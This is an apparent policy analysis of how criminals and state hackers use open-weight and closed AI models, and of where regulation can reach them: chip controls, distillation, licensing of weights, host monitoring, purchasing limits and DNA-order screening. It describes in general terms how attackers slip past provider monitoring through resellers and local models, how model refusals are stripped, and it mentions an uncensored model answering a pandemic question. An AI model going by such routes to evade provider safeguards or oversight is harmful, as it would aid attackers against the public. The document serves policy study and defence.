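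One major campaign was under way within ten days of the withdrawal. From October 17, CrowdStrike watched a China-linked group it calls Vapor Panda use ARTEX to attack organizations in at least 14 countries. The targets included foreign ministries and American defence companies. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike* (2026) puts the number of targeted organizations at more than 200. The group used DeepSeek and another commercial model, according to CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026).

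### Which models other attackers use

Most of the well-known cases from 2025 involved closed models. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) covers criminals who used the company's models to extort money and write ransomware, and a Chinese attacker who used Claude at nearly every stage of an operation. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed a second Chinese campaign. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Chinese Hackers Use Anthropic AI for Hacking... 80% of Attack 'Automated'*, Anthropic's model did about 80% of the work.

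Closed AI products remained popular with hackers in 2026. In April the security firm Expel described a group of fairly unskilled North Korean hackers who had infected more than 2,000 computers to steal cryptocurrency. The group used tools from OpenAI and other American companies for almost every part of the job, from writing malware to building websites for fake companies (Askhoma's *AI Tools Are Helping Mediocre North Korean Hackers Steal Millions*).

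By the summer, DeepSeek was appearing in more reports. *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* (Poireault, 2026) describes a Chinese-speaking hacker's attacks on Asian organizations. The security company Deepwatch reported that suspected Chinese state hackers used DeepSeek V4-Pro to plan attacks and Claude Code to carry them out. In August, *China's Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reported that state-linked groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began giving routine work to AI.

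Kimsuky, a North Korean spying group, offers the closest thing to a before-and-after comparison. In 2025 it used ChatGPT to help fake a South Korean military identity card, according to Fortune (2025). In August 2026 the South Korean security firm Genians found signs that the group had used or experimented with local models, which run on the user's own machines. The Block's *North Korea's Kimsuky integrates AI into cyberattacks targeting crypto and finance* (2026) describes these as offline systems. This would fit a shift from commercial models to local ones, which have no hosting company to receive complaints. But Genians also found signs that Kimsuky had used Cursor, an American coding product, so the group may have added local models without giving up commercial ones.

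These cases suggest that attackers use whatever is convenient and often combine open and closed products. A ban by one provider would then inconvenience an attacker, who may already be using a replacement.

### Why closed models keep their criminal customers

Closed models are usually more capable, and customers do not need expensive machines to run them. Their safeguards also deter attackers less when a request looks like ordinary security work.

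Resellers have weakened the price advantage that open-weight models should have. In *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (Lenhard, 2026), an engineer describes Chinese resellers offering American models at a fraction of the official price. One package gave customers $3,333 of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan, or about $60. The ten cheapest resellers had median discounts of 94% to 98%. Lenhard ties the trade to fraud, including the mass creation of accounts to collect free credit.

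At a 97% discount, the run on UK AISI's simulated network that cost $85 with Claude Opus would cost

$85 × 0.03 = $2.55

compared with $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro at its advertised price. The difference is too small to matter to someone stealing bank data, and the more expensive model got further into the network. A reseller may of course cheat its customers, for example by quietly supplying a weaker model.

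The resellers also hide their customers. *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (Markovic, 2026) describes how such services let people in China use American models even though the companies ban access from there. When a closed provider bans an account, it may therefore be banning a reseller's account, while the attacker using it continues through another.

### Cases that nobody sees

Providers can detect misuse only on their own services. Anthropic can discover that a criminal uses Claude by monitoring accounts, but it cannot monitor someone who uses DeepSeek. Reports from closed providers will therefore mostly describe misuse of closed models, regardless of which models most criminals prefer.

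CrowdStrike learned which models the bank attacker used because the attacker left files publicly accessible, and Vapor Panda made a similar mistake. A more careful attacker running a model on their own machine would leave no account for a provider to monitor and no open server for CrowdStrike to find. The public record therefore probably misses more local use than any other kind, and local use is also the hardest to stop.

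The FBI's finding about ARTEX may be biased the other way. ARTEX is a Chinese-language tool, and many of its users probably live in China, where American companies don't officially sell their models. Those users would often choose DeepSeek even if American models had no safeguards. The finding is good evidence about people who attack with ARTEX but weak evidence about criminals in general.

Offenders do use open-weight models, but the record can't show how many do so because of safeguards on other models. Estimating *m* would require following attackers after a closed provider had blocked them and measuring the harm they went on to do. Counting the models named in threat reports can't provide that estimate, even with many more reports.

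In the Korean case, stopping the attacker through the models depended on whether the attacker kept buying access from others, and whether a reseller or host was willing to notice the attacks and cut off a paying customer.

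## Where rules can still reach open-weight models

The attacker in South Korea probably paid a reseller for access to DeepSeek, so at least two companies could have cut it off. Other companies and governments have some control while a developer is training a model, or later, when an attacker needs something no model can supply. Since Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026, American officials, legislators and AI companies have been arguing about which of these enforcement points to use.

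### The dispute after Kimi K3

Kimi K3 was cheap and performed well, so many American companies had reason to use it. Within days of its launch, Trump administration officials were considering purchasing limits and security warnings to discourage its use without banning it outright, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were possible. An essay on Lawfare, a website about national security law, also mentions the idea of making companies liable for hosting Chinese models.

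Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organizations responded with an open letter warning against broad restrictions on open models. They argued that open weights widen access to AI, strengthen competition and give customers more control. They also claimed that open weights make safeguards easier to develop, and that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. Some of them had a lot to lose from restrictions. Nvidia sells chips that run these models, Microsoft rents out computers to people who use the models, and Nvidia and Meta both publish models of their own.

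Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied on the company's website in late July. He agreed with much of the letter and wrote that Anthropic had never called for a ban on open-weight models. But he thought the claims about safeguards and defenders were at least as likely to be wrong as right, and that testing should settle them. Instead of a ban, he proposed keeping powerful chips out of China, stopping the large-scale copying of closed models, and testing every sufficiently capable model before release.

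Some people had accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its business. Amodei opposed banning American companies from using Chinese models, which would probably have helped Anthropic's sales the most. But the measures he proposed, chip controls and action against copying, would also hold back Anthropic's cheapest competitors, so they don't rule out a commercial motive. Whether the measures would work depends on whom each one would reach, not on his motives.

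### Chips and chipmaking equipment

Amodei wants the United States to stop selling China powerful AI chips and the machines that make them, and to crack down on smuggling. China can't yet make enough of these chips itself. Since more computing power generally produces a more capable model, he expects Chinese developers to fall further behind without American chips.

This rule would apply to a few large manufacturers and, through them, affect every developer in China, including any that secretly train models for the Chinese military. Amodei worries most about those secret models. He considers the misuse of open-weight models a secondary concern and expects chip controls to help with it only indirectly.

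The controls would do nothing about models that people have already downloaded, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. Suppose a chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and spends 40% of that capacity on useful work. Training a model at the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 operations would then take

10^25 ÷ (0.4 × 10^15) = 2.5 × 10^10 seconds, or about 800 years on one chip

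Training would take a developer about 800 such chips for a year, or 3,200 for three months, while running GLM-5.3 takes at least four. A shortage severe enough to stop a laboratory from training its next model would barely affect a criminal group running the previous one, and the group could also rent chips in another country.

Chip controls could make Chinese models less capable, but they may also give developers another reason to publish weights. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* describes Beijing's support for open weights as a deliberate response to a shortage of computing power. A developer without enough chips to serve customers around the world loses less by letting them run the model themselves.

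The United States has restricted exports of its best AI chips to China since 2022, although it has changed which ones it allows several times. Smuggling has weakened the rules, and AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) refers to cases that went unpunished. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar Supports Trump Administration's Actions to Stop China's AI Theft*, the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a bill on export controls in April 2026, though a committee vote is only an early step towards a law.

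Leading Chinese AI founders cited by the Jamestown Foundation think a shortage of computing power leaves China about two years behind the United States. Yet the best open-weight models trail by only 4 to 7 months in hacking. Amodei thinks distillation explains part of the difference between these figures.

### Copying closed models through their answers

Distilling a closed model on a large scale takes many accounts and an enormous number of requests. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported in November that federal investigators had found major Chinese developers doing this through fraudulent accounts and proxy networks, which hide where requests come from. Three American security agencies had published a joint advisory in September.

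Amodei argues that distillation takes much less computing than training from scratch, so it lets Chinese developers get around part of the chip controls. He thinks it can bring them within a few months of the best American models, but not past them. If he is right, stopping distillation would lengthen the capability lag, so *r* (relative harm after the move) for the most difficult attacks would stay low for longer.

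A rule could require closed providers to verify their heaviest customers and warn each other about suspicious accounts, and the government could penalize companies that benefit from the copying. The penalties would reach Chinese developers that want to do business abroad. The checks would often miss requests that come through resellers, because thousands of ordinary customers sharing an account can look much like one company collecting training data. The two House committees also found that American firms were helping to supply data used to train Chinese models, and a crackdown on fraudulent accounts wouldn't affect that trade.

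We don't know how much longer the lag would become. Z.ai credits the improvement in GLM-5.3 to training by trial and error. If so, stopping distillation might not have prevented it. But a company suspected of copying has a reason to play down distillation, and Anthropic has a reason to emphasize it.

Bessent said in July that the administration could sanction Chinese AI companies found guilty of stealing intellectual property through distillation. AsiaOne reported on November 20 that officials had not yet taken punitive action. A House bill would set up a process for deterring AI theft.

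The Commerce Department has also considered adding several Chinese AI laboratories to its Entity List. The list mainly restricts what people can sell to a company, so it does little to stop anyone from downloading the models it gives away. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* says that listing the laboratories would effectively block Americans from using their technology without a licence. That seems doubtful, because Z.ai is already on the list under its former name, Zhipu, and its GLM models are widely used on the American service OpenRouter.

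### The decision to publish weights

The Chinese government could cut the supply of capable open-weight models much more sharply than the US government could, because only a handful of Chinese companies train the leading ones and none of them can easily defy it.

In July, Reuters reported that China's Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. The options included barring public release, according to CNAS (2026), an American security think tank. The Next Web's *China weighs curbing overseas access to its top AI models* adds that the talks covered both closed and open-weight models, including some unreleased ones.

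On October 16, China published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies. The controls would apply to deploying a model abroad if it contains restricted technology, but not to offering access through an API, which lets customers' software send requests to a model on someone else's computers (AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026)). A company like Z.ai could therefore keep selling foreign customers API access to such a model but might need permission to give them the weights. CNAS described the draft as a possible shift away from Beijing's long-standing support for open-weight models.

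The shift may be small. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), from a Chinese state newspaper, describes the outright bans as covering models trained on sensitive national data and AI agents that serve defence, central government or critical networks. Companies could still export restricted technology if they followed the rules. The effect would depend largely on whether officials decided that a general model like Kimi contained restricted technology, and on how readily they approved exports. China wants its open models to be influential abroad and uses them to help its own chipmakers, so officials have reasons to keep approving releases.

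The draft is meant to protect Chinese technology, not to prevent crime abroad. But if Chinese developers stopped releasing their best weights, misuse would become easier to control, because a provider would again be monitoring each model's use. Foreign victims would have little influence over those providers in China. Existing copies of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 would still circulate and slowly become outdated.

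American policy is moving towards publishing more weights. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a September bill to promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones. According to an essay on Just Security, shutting down American open-weight development would probably just send users to Chinese models, because most governments, universities and start-ups can't afford to train their own.

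More American models might win customers from Moonshot or Alibaba, but they would reduce misuse only if they were also harder to misuse, because an attacker who can remove a model's refusals doesn't care where it was made. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) wants the government to make safer open-weight models a national priority. This plan depends on developers finding safeguards that still work after someone downloads the model. Amodei thinks research by Anthropic and AE Studio on training models in modules may help.

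### Whether the First Amendment protects weights

The United States could require developers to get a licence before they publish the weights of a capable model. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) suggests borrowing from aircraft design certification or the staged approval of drugs. The main legal obstacle is free speech. If weights count as speech, a licence to publish them is a prior restraint. The Bernstein and Junger cases left this question open even for encryption source code.

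*There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) makes a good argument that weights differ from source code, because people use source code to express ideas to each other, while weights work mainly as instructions for a machine. A cryptographer could learn something by reading the few pages of Bernstein's program, but nobody could learn anything by reading 700 billion numbers. Researchers do, however, use other software to study weights and find out how models work. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* similarly concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights.

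Another essay on Lawfare argues that language models are made from human expression and have a good claim to be "pure speech" themselves, though it accepts that this is contestable. If they are, restrictions on them would face *strict scrutiny*, so the government would have to show a compelling reason and limit speech no more than necessary. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* gives a reason to doubt the claim. ChatGPT can name Paul as the best Beatle when the user and everyone at OpenAI disagree, so it is hard to say who is speaking. It doesn't claim, however, that every law on weights would be constitutional.

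Rozenshtein's argument seems stronger for rules about what a model can do, such as build exploits, than for rules about the opinions it expresses. No court has decided the question, so *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing scheme from the start.

A law could address the Bernstein panel's objections to the export licences by including a published standard for dangerous ability, a deadline for decisions and a right of appeal. Publishing the standard might be awkward, because the benchmark used in the current federal review is classified.

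A ban on sharing a published model raises this problem, but most of the other measures in the dispute do not, because they restrict hardware sales, fraud or the government's own purchases. The models at issue are mostly Chinese, so the challenge to a ban might well come from an American website that hosts them or a researcher who wants to post a modified copy.

### Testing as a condition of market access

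MacCarthy proposes requiring every AI model, open or closed, foreign or domestic, to comply with American safety rules before entering the American market. Developers would have to assess their models and reduce the risks to an acceptable level, and the government would ban models that failed. Amodei also wants to require testing of all sufficiently capable models for risks in hacking, biology and alignment, but would exempt less capable ones, such as those from start-ups and universities.

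Both proposals go well beyond the current federal review, which is voluntary and appears to leave out open-weight models. MacCarthy partly attributes that gap to a campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association, a new industry group. The campaign began in response to talk of restrictions on Chinese models, and he thinks it "overshot its mark" by also winning an exemption from safety checks. Meta has put one version of its Muse Spark model on sale as a closed model and plans to publish the weights of the next, and it would be strange if the published version needed less testing.

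Testers can remove an open-weight model's refusals and then measure what it can do, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. A developer whose model failed that test would have to take out the dangerous ability or keep the weights private, because adding more refusals wouldn't help it pass. Such a test is a better answer than MacCarthy's to the common objection that testing an open-weight model's safeguards is pointless when users can remove them. MacCarthy replies that people can also get around the safeguards of closed models, by distilling or fine-tuning them. This is true but not very convincing, because distillation takes a great deal of work and the provider has a chance to notice it.

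The market-access condition would reach developers who earn money from American customers or hope to. That may increasingly include laboratories that give their models away, since the House committees found that new licences from Chinese developers require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. If Moonshot started charging companies of that size, it would have more to lose by being shut out of the American market.

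The proposal would not reach a developer that never wanted American revenue, or people who downloaded a model before it failed testing. MacCarthy recognizes that the remaining problem is offshore companies and customers beyond the reach of American law. He proposes cooperating with China on a few narrow risks that both countries want to avoid, such as biological weapons. In August he suggested using the AI safety talks that the two governments planned to start in September. Amodei also thinks testing would have to be global to be effective. No American law yet requires such testing.

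### Model-sharing sites and hosts

To enforce a ban on a model that has failed its tests, the government would need help from companies other than the model's developer. MacCarthy points to Hugging Face, where people download weights, and to the cloud companies Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose computers many people use to run them. All four companies are subject to American law.

Model-sharing sites would have to remove banned models and modified copies of them. People could still pass on copies they already had, and size is not much of an obstacle. A connection that carries 100 million bits a second could download the 700 gigabytes of GLM-5.3 in

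700 × 10^9 bytes × 8 bits ÷ 10^8 bits per second = 56,000 seconds, or about 16 hours

A private archive with a few hundred users could therefore keep even the largest models available. Modified copies would also be hard to recognize, because anyone can rename a model or retrain it slightly. The methods for tracing a model's ancestry would help if sites had to use them.

A rule for hosts has an advantage over removal, because hosts can watch what people do with a model. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Truth on the Market, 2026) argues for abandoning export controls on models and suggests that the companies providing access are often in the best position to act. Khawam is less opposed to export controls, but thinks that after a model is published they can work only at the right chokepoints (*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, 2026).

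There are two ways to write such a rule. One is to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models, which would push American hosts to drop them. Airbnb told Reuters that it runs Chinese models only through approved American service providers, so this rule would directly affect it and many other lawful businesses. The other is to require American hosts to monitor for misuse and identify their customers, including those who come through resellers. This would apply to every open-weight model they run, whether it is American or from another country, as GLM and DeepSeek are. The second rule is much better aimed at attackers, and it wouldn't take a cheap product away from anyone who uses it lawfully.

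Neither version would reach foreign hosts, small models on laptops or people who rent servers from a company that doesn't check what they run. An attacker could also buy access directly from the Chinese developer. MacCarthy replies that governments ban guns and child sexual abuse material even though some people break the law. A ban would push dangerous models underground, where they would not appeal to ordinary companies and users.

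Critics fear this because use that moves underground is harder to see. At present, an attacker who uses an American host for convenience gives that host a chance to notice. If American hosts dropped every Chinese model, most lawful users would probably switch to something else, and the attackers would move to foreign hosts that answer fewer questions. For harmful use, *m* (the share of blocked harm that moves) could be close to 1. The case for a ban is therefore strongest for models that nobody should be running and weakest for ordinary models that attackers happen to like. In December 2026 the United States still had no federal rule of either kind for hosts.

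### Business users and government purchasing

Much of the American debate is about lawful users. The joint House report found that American companies, from start-ups to the Fortune 500, were already using Chinese open-weight models widely, and that much of this use was hard to track. The models were cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best American ones. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen in its customer service agent, DoorDash sends some internal tasks to Kimi, and the maker of the coding tool Cursor built its Composer 2 model on a version of Kimi. The three most used models on OpenRouter in October were Chinese, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. A US government website also used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

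The committee chairs, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, compare this with the spread of telecoms equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small rural carriers kept buying it because it was affordable and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairs think AI models will be even harder to remove, because a company can adapt one, rename it and build it into other products.

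But the comparison seems to overstate the cost of replacing an AI model. The job involves no work on towers, and the report itself estimates that it can take months. Tracing the models may well be harder than replacing them.

The report contains 12 recommendations. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, lists several of them:

- an initiative to build American open-weight models,
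- a standard for recording where a model comes from,
- an "AI bill of materials", which would list the AI models inside a product,
- systematic testing of Chinese models, and
- a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and in sensitive parts of critical infrastructure.

The chairs also urged President Trump to give American developers of open-weight models access to federal computing resources and to have government agencies use their products. An earlier bill, the No Adversarial AI Act, would bar federal agencies from using models from companies such as DeepSeek without approval from Congress and the White House budget office, according to MeriTalk.

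Reuters reported in November that the Trump administration had considered a milder measure, which would require companies like Airbnb to state on their websites that they use Chinese models. Officials hoped this would discourage companies from using the models and avoid new restrictions that might anger the industry or Beijing. It wasn't clear whether the idea had much support in the administration.

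Amodei objects to limits on business use because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". For attacks, this is hard to dispute. The person who broke into the Korean banks would not have posted a notice about using DeepSeek, and no purchasing rule would have applied to them. In the displacement formula, *b* (the share of harm that safeguards block) would be close to zero. The limits would also take little money from Chinese developers, because a company that downloads a free model or uses an American host may pay them nothing.

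The chairs, however, worry mostly that American companies will come to depend on Chinese suppliers and that Chinese models may behave in ways that ordinary tests don't detect. Limits on purchasing apply to the right people for those dangers, because the businesses and agencies that use the models are the ones at risk. The House proposals can therefore make sense even if Amodei's objection is right, but they shouldn't count as protection against criminals.

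Purchasing limits also need to define what counts as a Chinese model. Thomson Reuters, which owns Reuters, told the news agency that it had "substantially retrained" the version of Qwen it uses and runs it on its own systems. A broad definition would cover that model and many others whose origins their users may not know. A narrow one would let a company avoid the limits by retraining a model slightly or buying a renamed copy.

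A rule that punishes companies for disclosing which models they use could make those models harder to trace. When someone finds a flaw in a model, security staff need an accurate list of the models in use. An AI bill of materials shared only with customers and regulators would provide that list without public shaming, so companies would have less reason to hide what they use.

### Orders for synthetic DNA

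Some attacks need materials as well as knowledge. MacCarthy describes a test by Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI, who asked a Chinese open-weight model that doesn't refuse requests how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic. The model answered, though MacCarthy doesn't say whether the instructions would have worked. When scientists first made poliovirus from scratch in 2002, they assembled it from short pieces of DNA bought from a commercial supplier.

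A screening rule would require companies that sell custom-made DNA to compare each order with the genetic sequences of known pathogens and toxins, and to check who the customer is before shipping anything suspicious. These checks would apply to anyone who placed such an order, whichever AI model they had used and wherever they had run it, and the supplier wouldn't need to know that AI was involved.

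Screening would miss people who buy from a supplier that doesn't check, split an order among several suppliers, or own a benchtop DNA-making machine. AI could also help someone design a harmful sequence that doesn't closely match anything on the list. Amodei fears that capable models could show people how to turn viruses into weapons with widely available materials, and if so, screening would catch fewer attackers. But a would-be attacker still needs laboratory skill and equipment, and each suspicious order gives somebody a chance to call the police.

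Many large suppliers of synthetic DNA already screen orders voluntarily. In the United States, a 2024 framework would have required federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it. Even the original version did not cover buyers using private money, who are more worrying.

Hacking has fewer steps where rules can intervene, because a model can find a flaw, write the exploit and use it without any physical material. A thief still has to sell the stolen data or move the money, and police and banks can intervene then, but the victims have already lost their data.

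### Using the capability lag to prepare

Defenders can also prepare before open-weight models catch up, as the organizations with early access to Mythos Preview did, without controlling who uses the models. Amodei's proposals on chips and distillation would also help if they made open-weight models take longer to catch up. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, argue for preparing society in this way alongside technical safeguards and new standards.

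To benefit, defenders have to finish three jobs in time:

time to find a flaw + time to write a fix + time to install it < capability lag

Suppose defenders need 30 days to find a flaw, 45 to write the fix and 60 to install it everywhere, or 135 days in total. With a lag of seven months (about 210 days), they finish 75 days early. With a lag of four months (about 120 days), they finish 15 days late. If they halved the installation time, they would need only 105 days and would finish in time even with the shorter lag.

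These numbers are invented, but installing fixes faster is probably the best way to save time. Attackers can use a published fix to find the flaw, as the experiment with GLM-5.3 and Firefox showed, so every day between publication and installation carries extra risk. The review of South Korean financial firms found that missing updates and unsupported systems were common. A longer lag doesn't help a firm that never installs updates, and a system whose maker no longer writes fixes needs to be replaced.

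Governments can help by giving defenders early access to new models, paying for repairs to widely used free software, and requiring banks and hospitals to install urgent fixes by a deadline. The House report recommends several measures to share information about threats and strengthen defences. Unlike the report's proposed limits on Chinese models, these measures would protect against every attacker, including those using a closed model or no AI.

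A few months' delay helps defenders much less in biology. Amodei points out that defending against a new pandemic virus takes years even in the best case, as the American programme to develop Covid vaccines showed. Suppose preparing a defence took two years and started when a closed model first showed a dangerous skill. If open-weight models caught up as quickly in biology as in hacking, one would have the same skill 17 to 20 months before the defence was ready.
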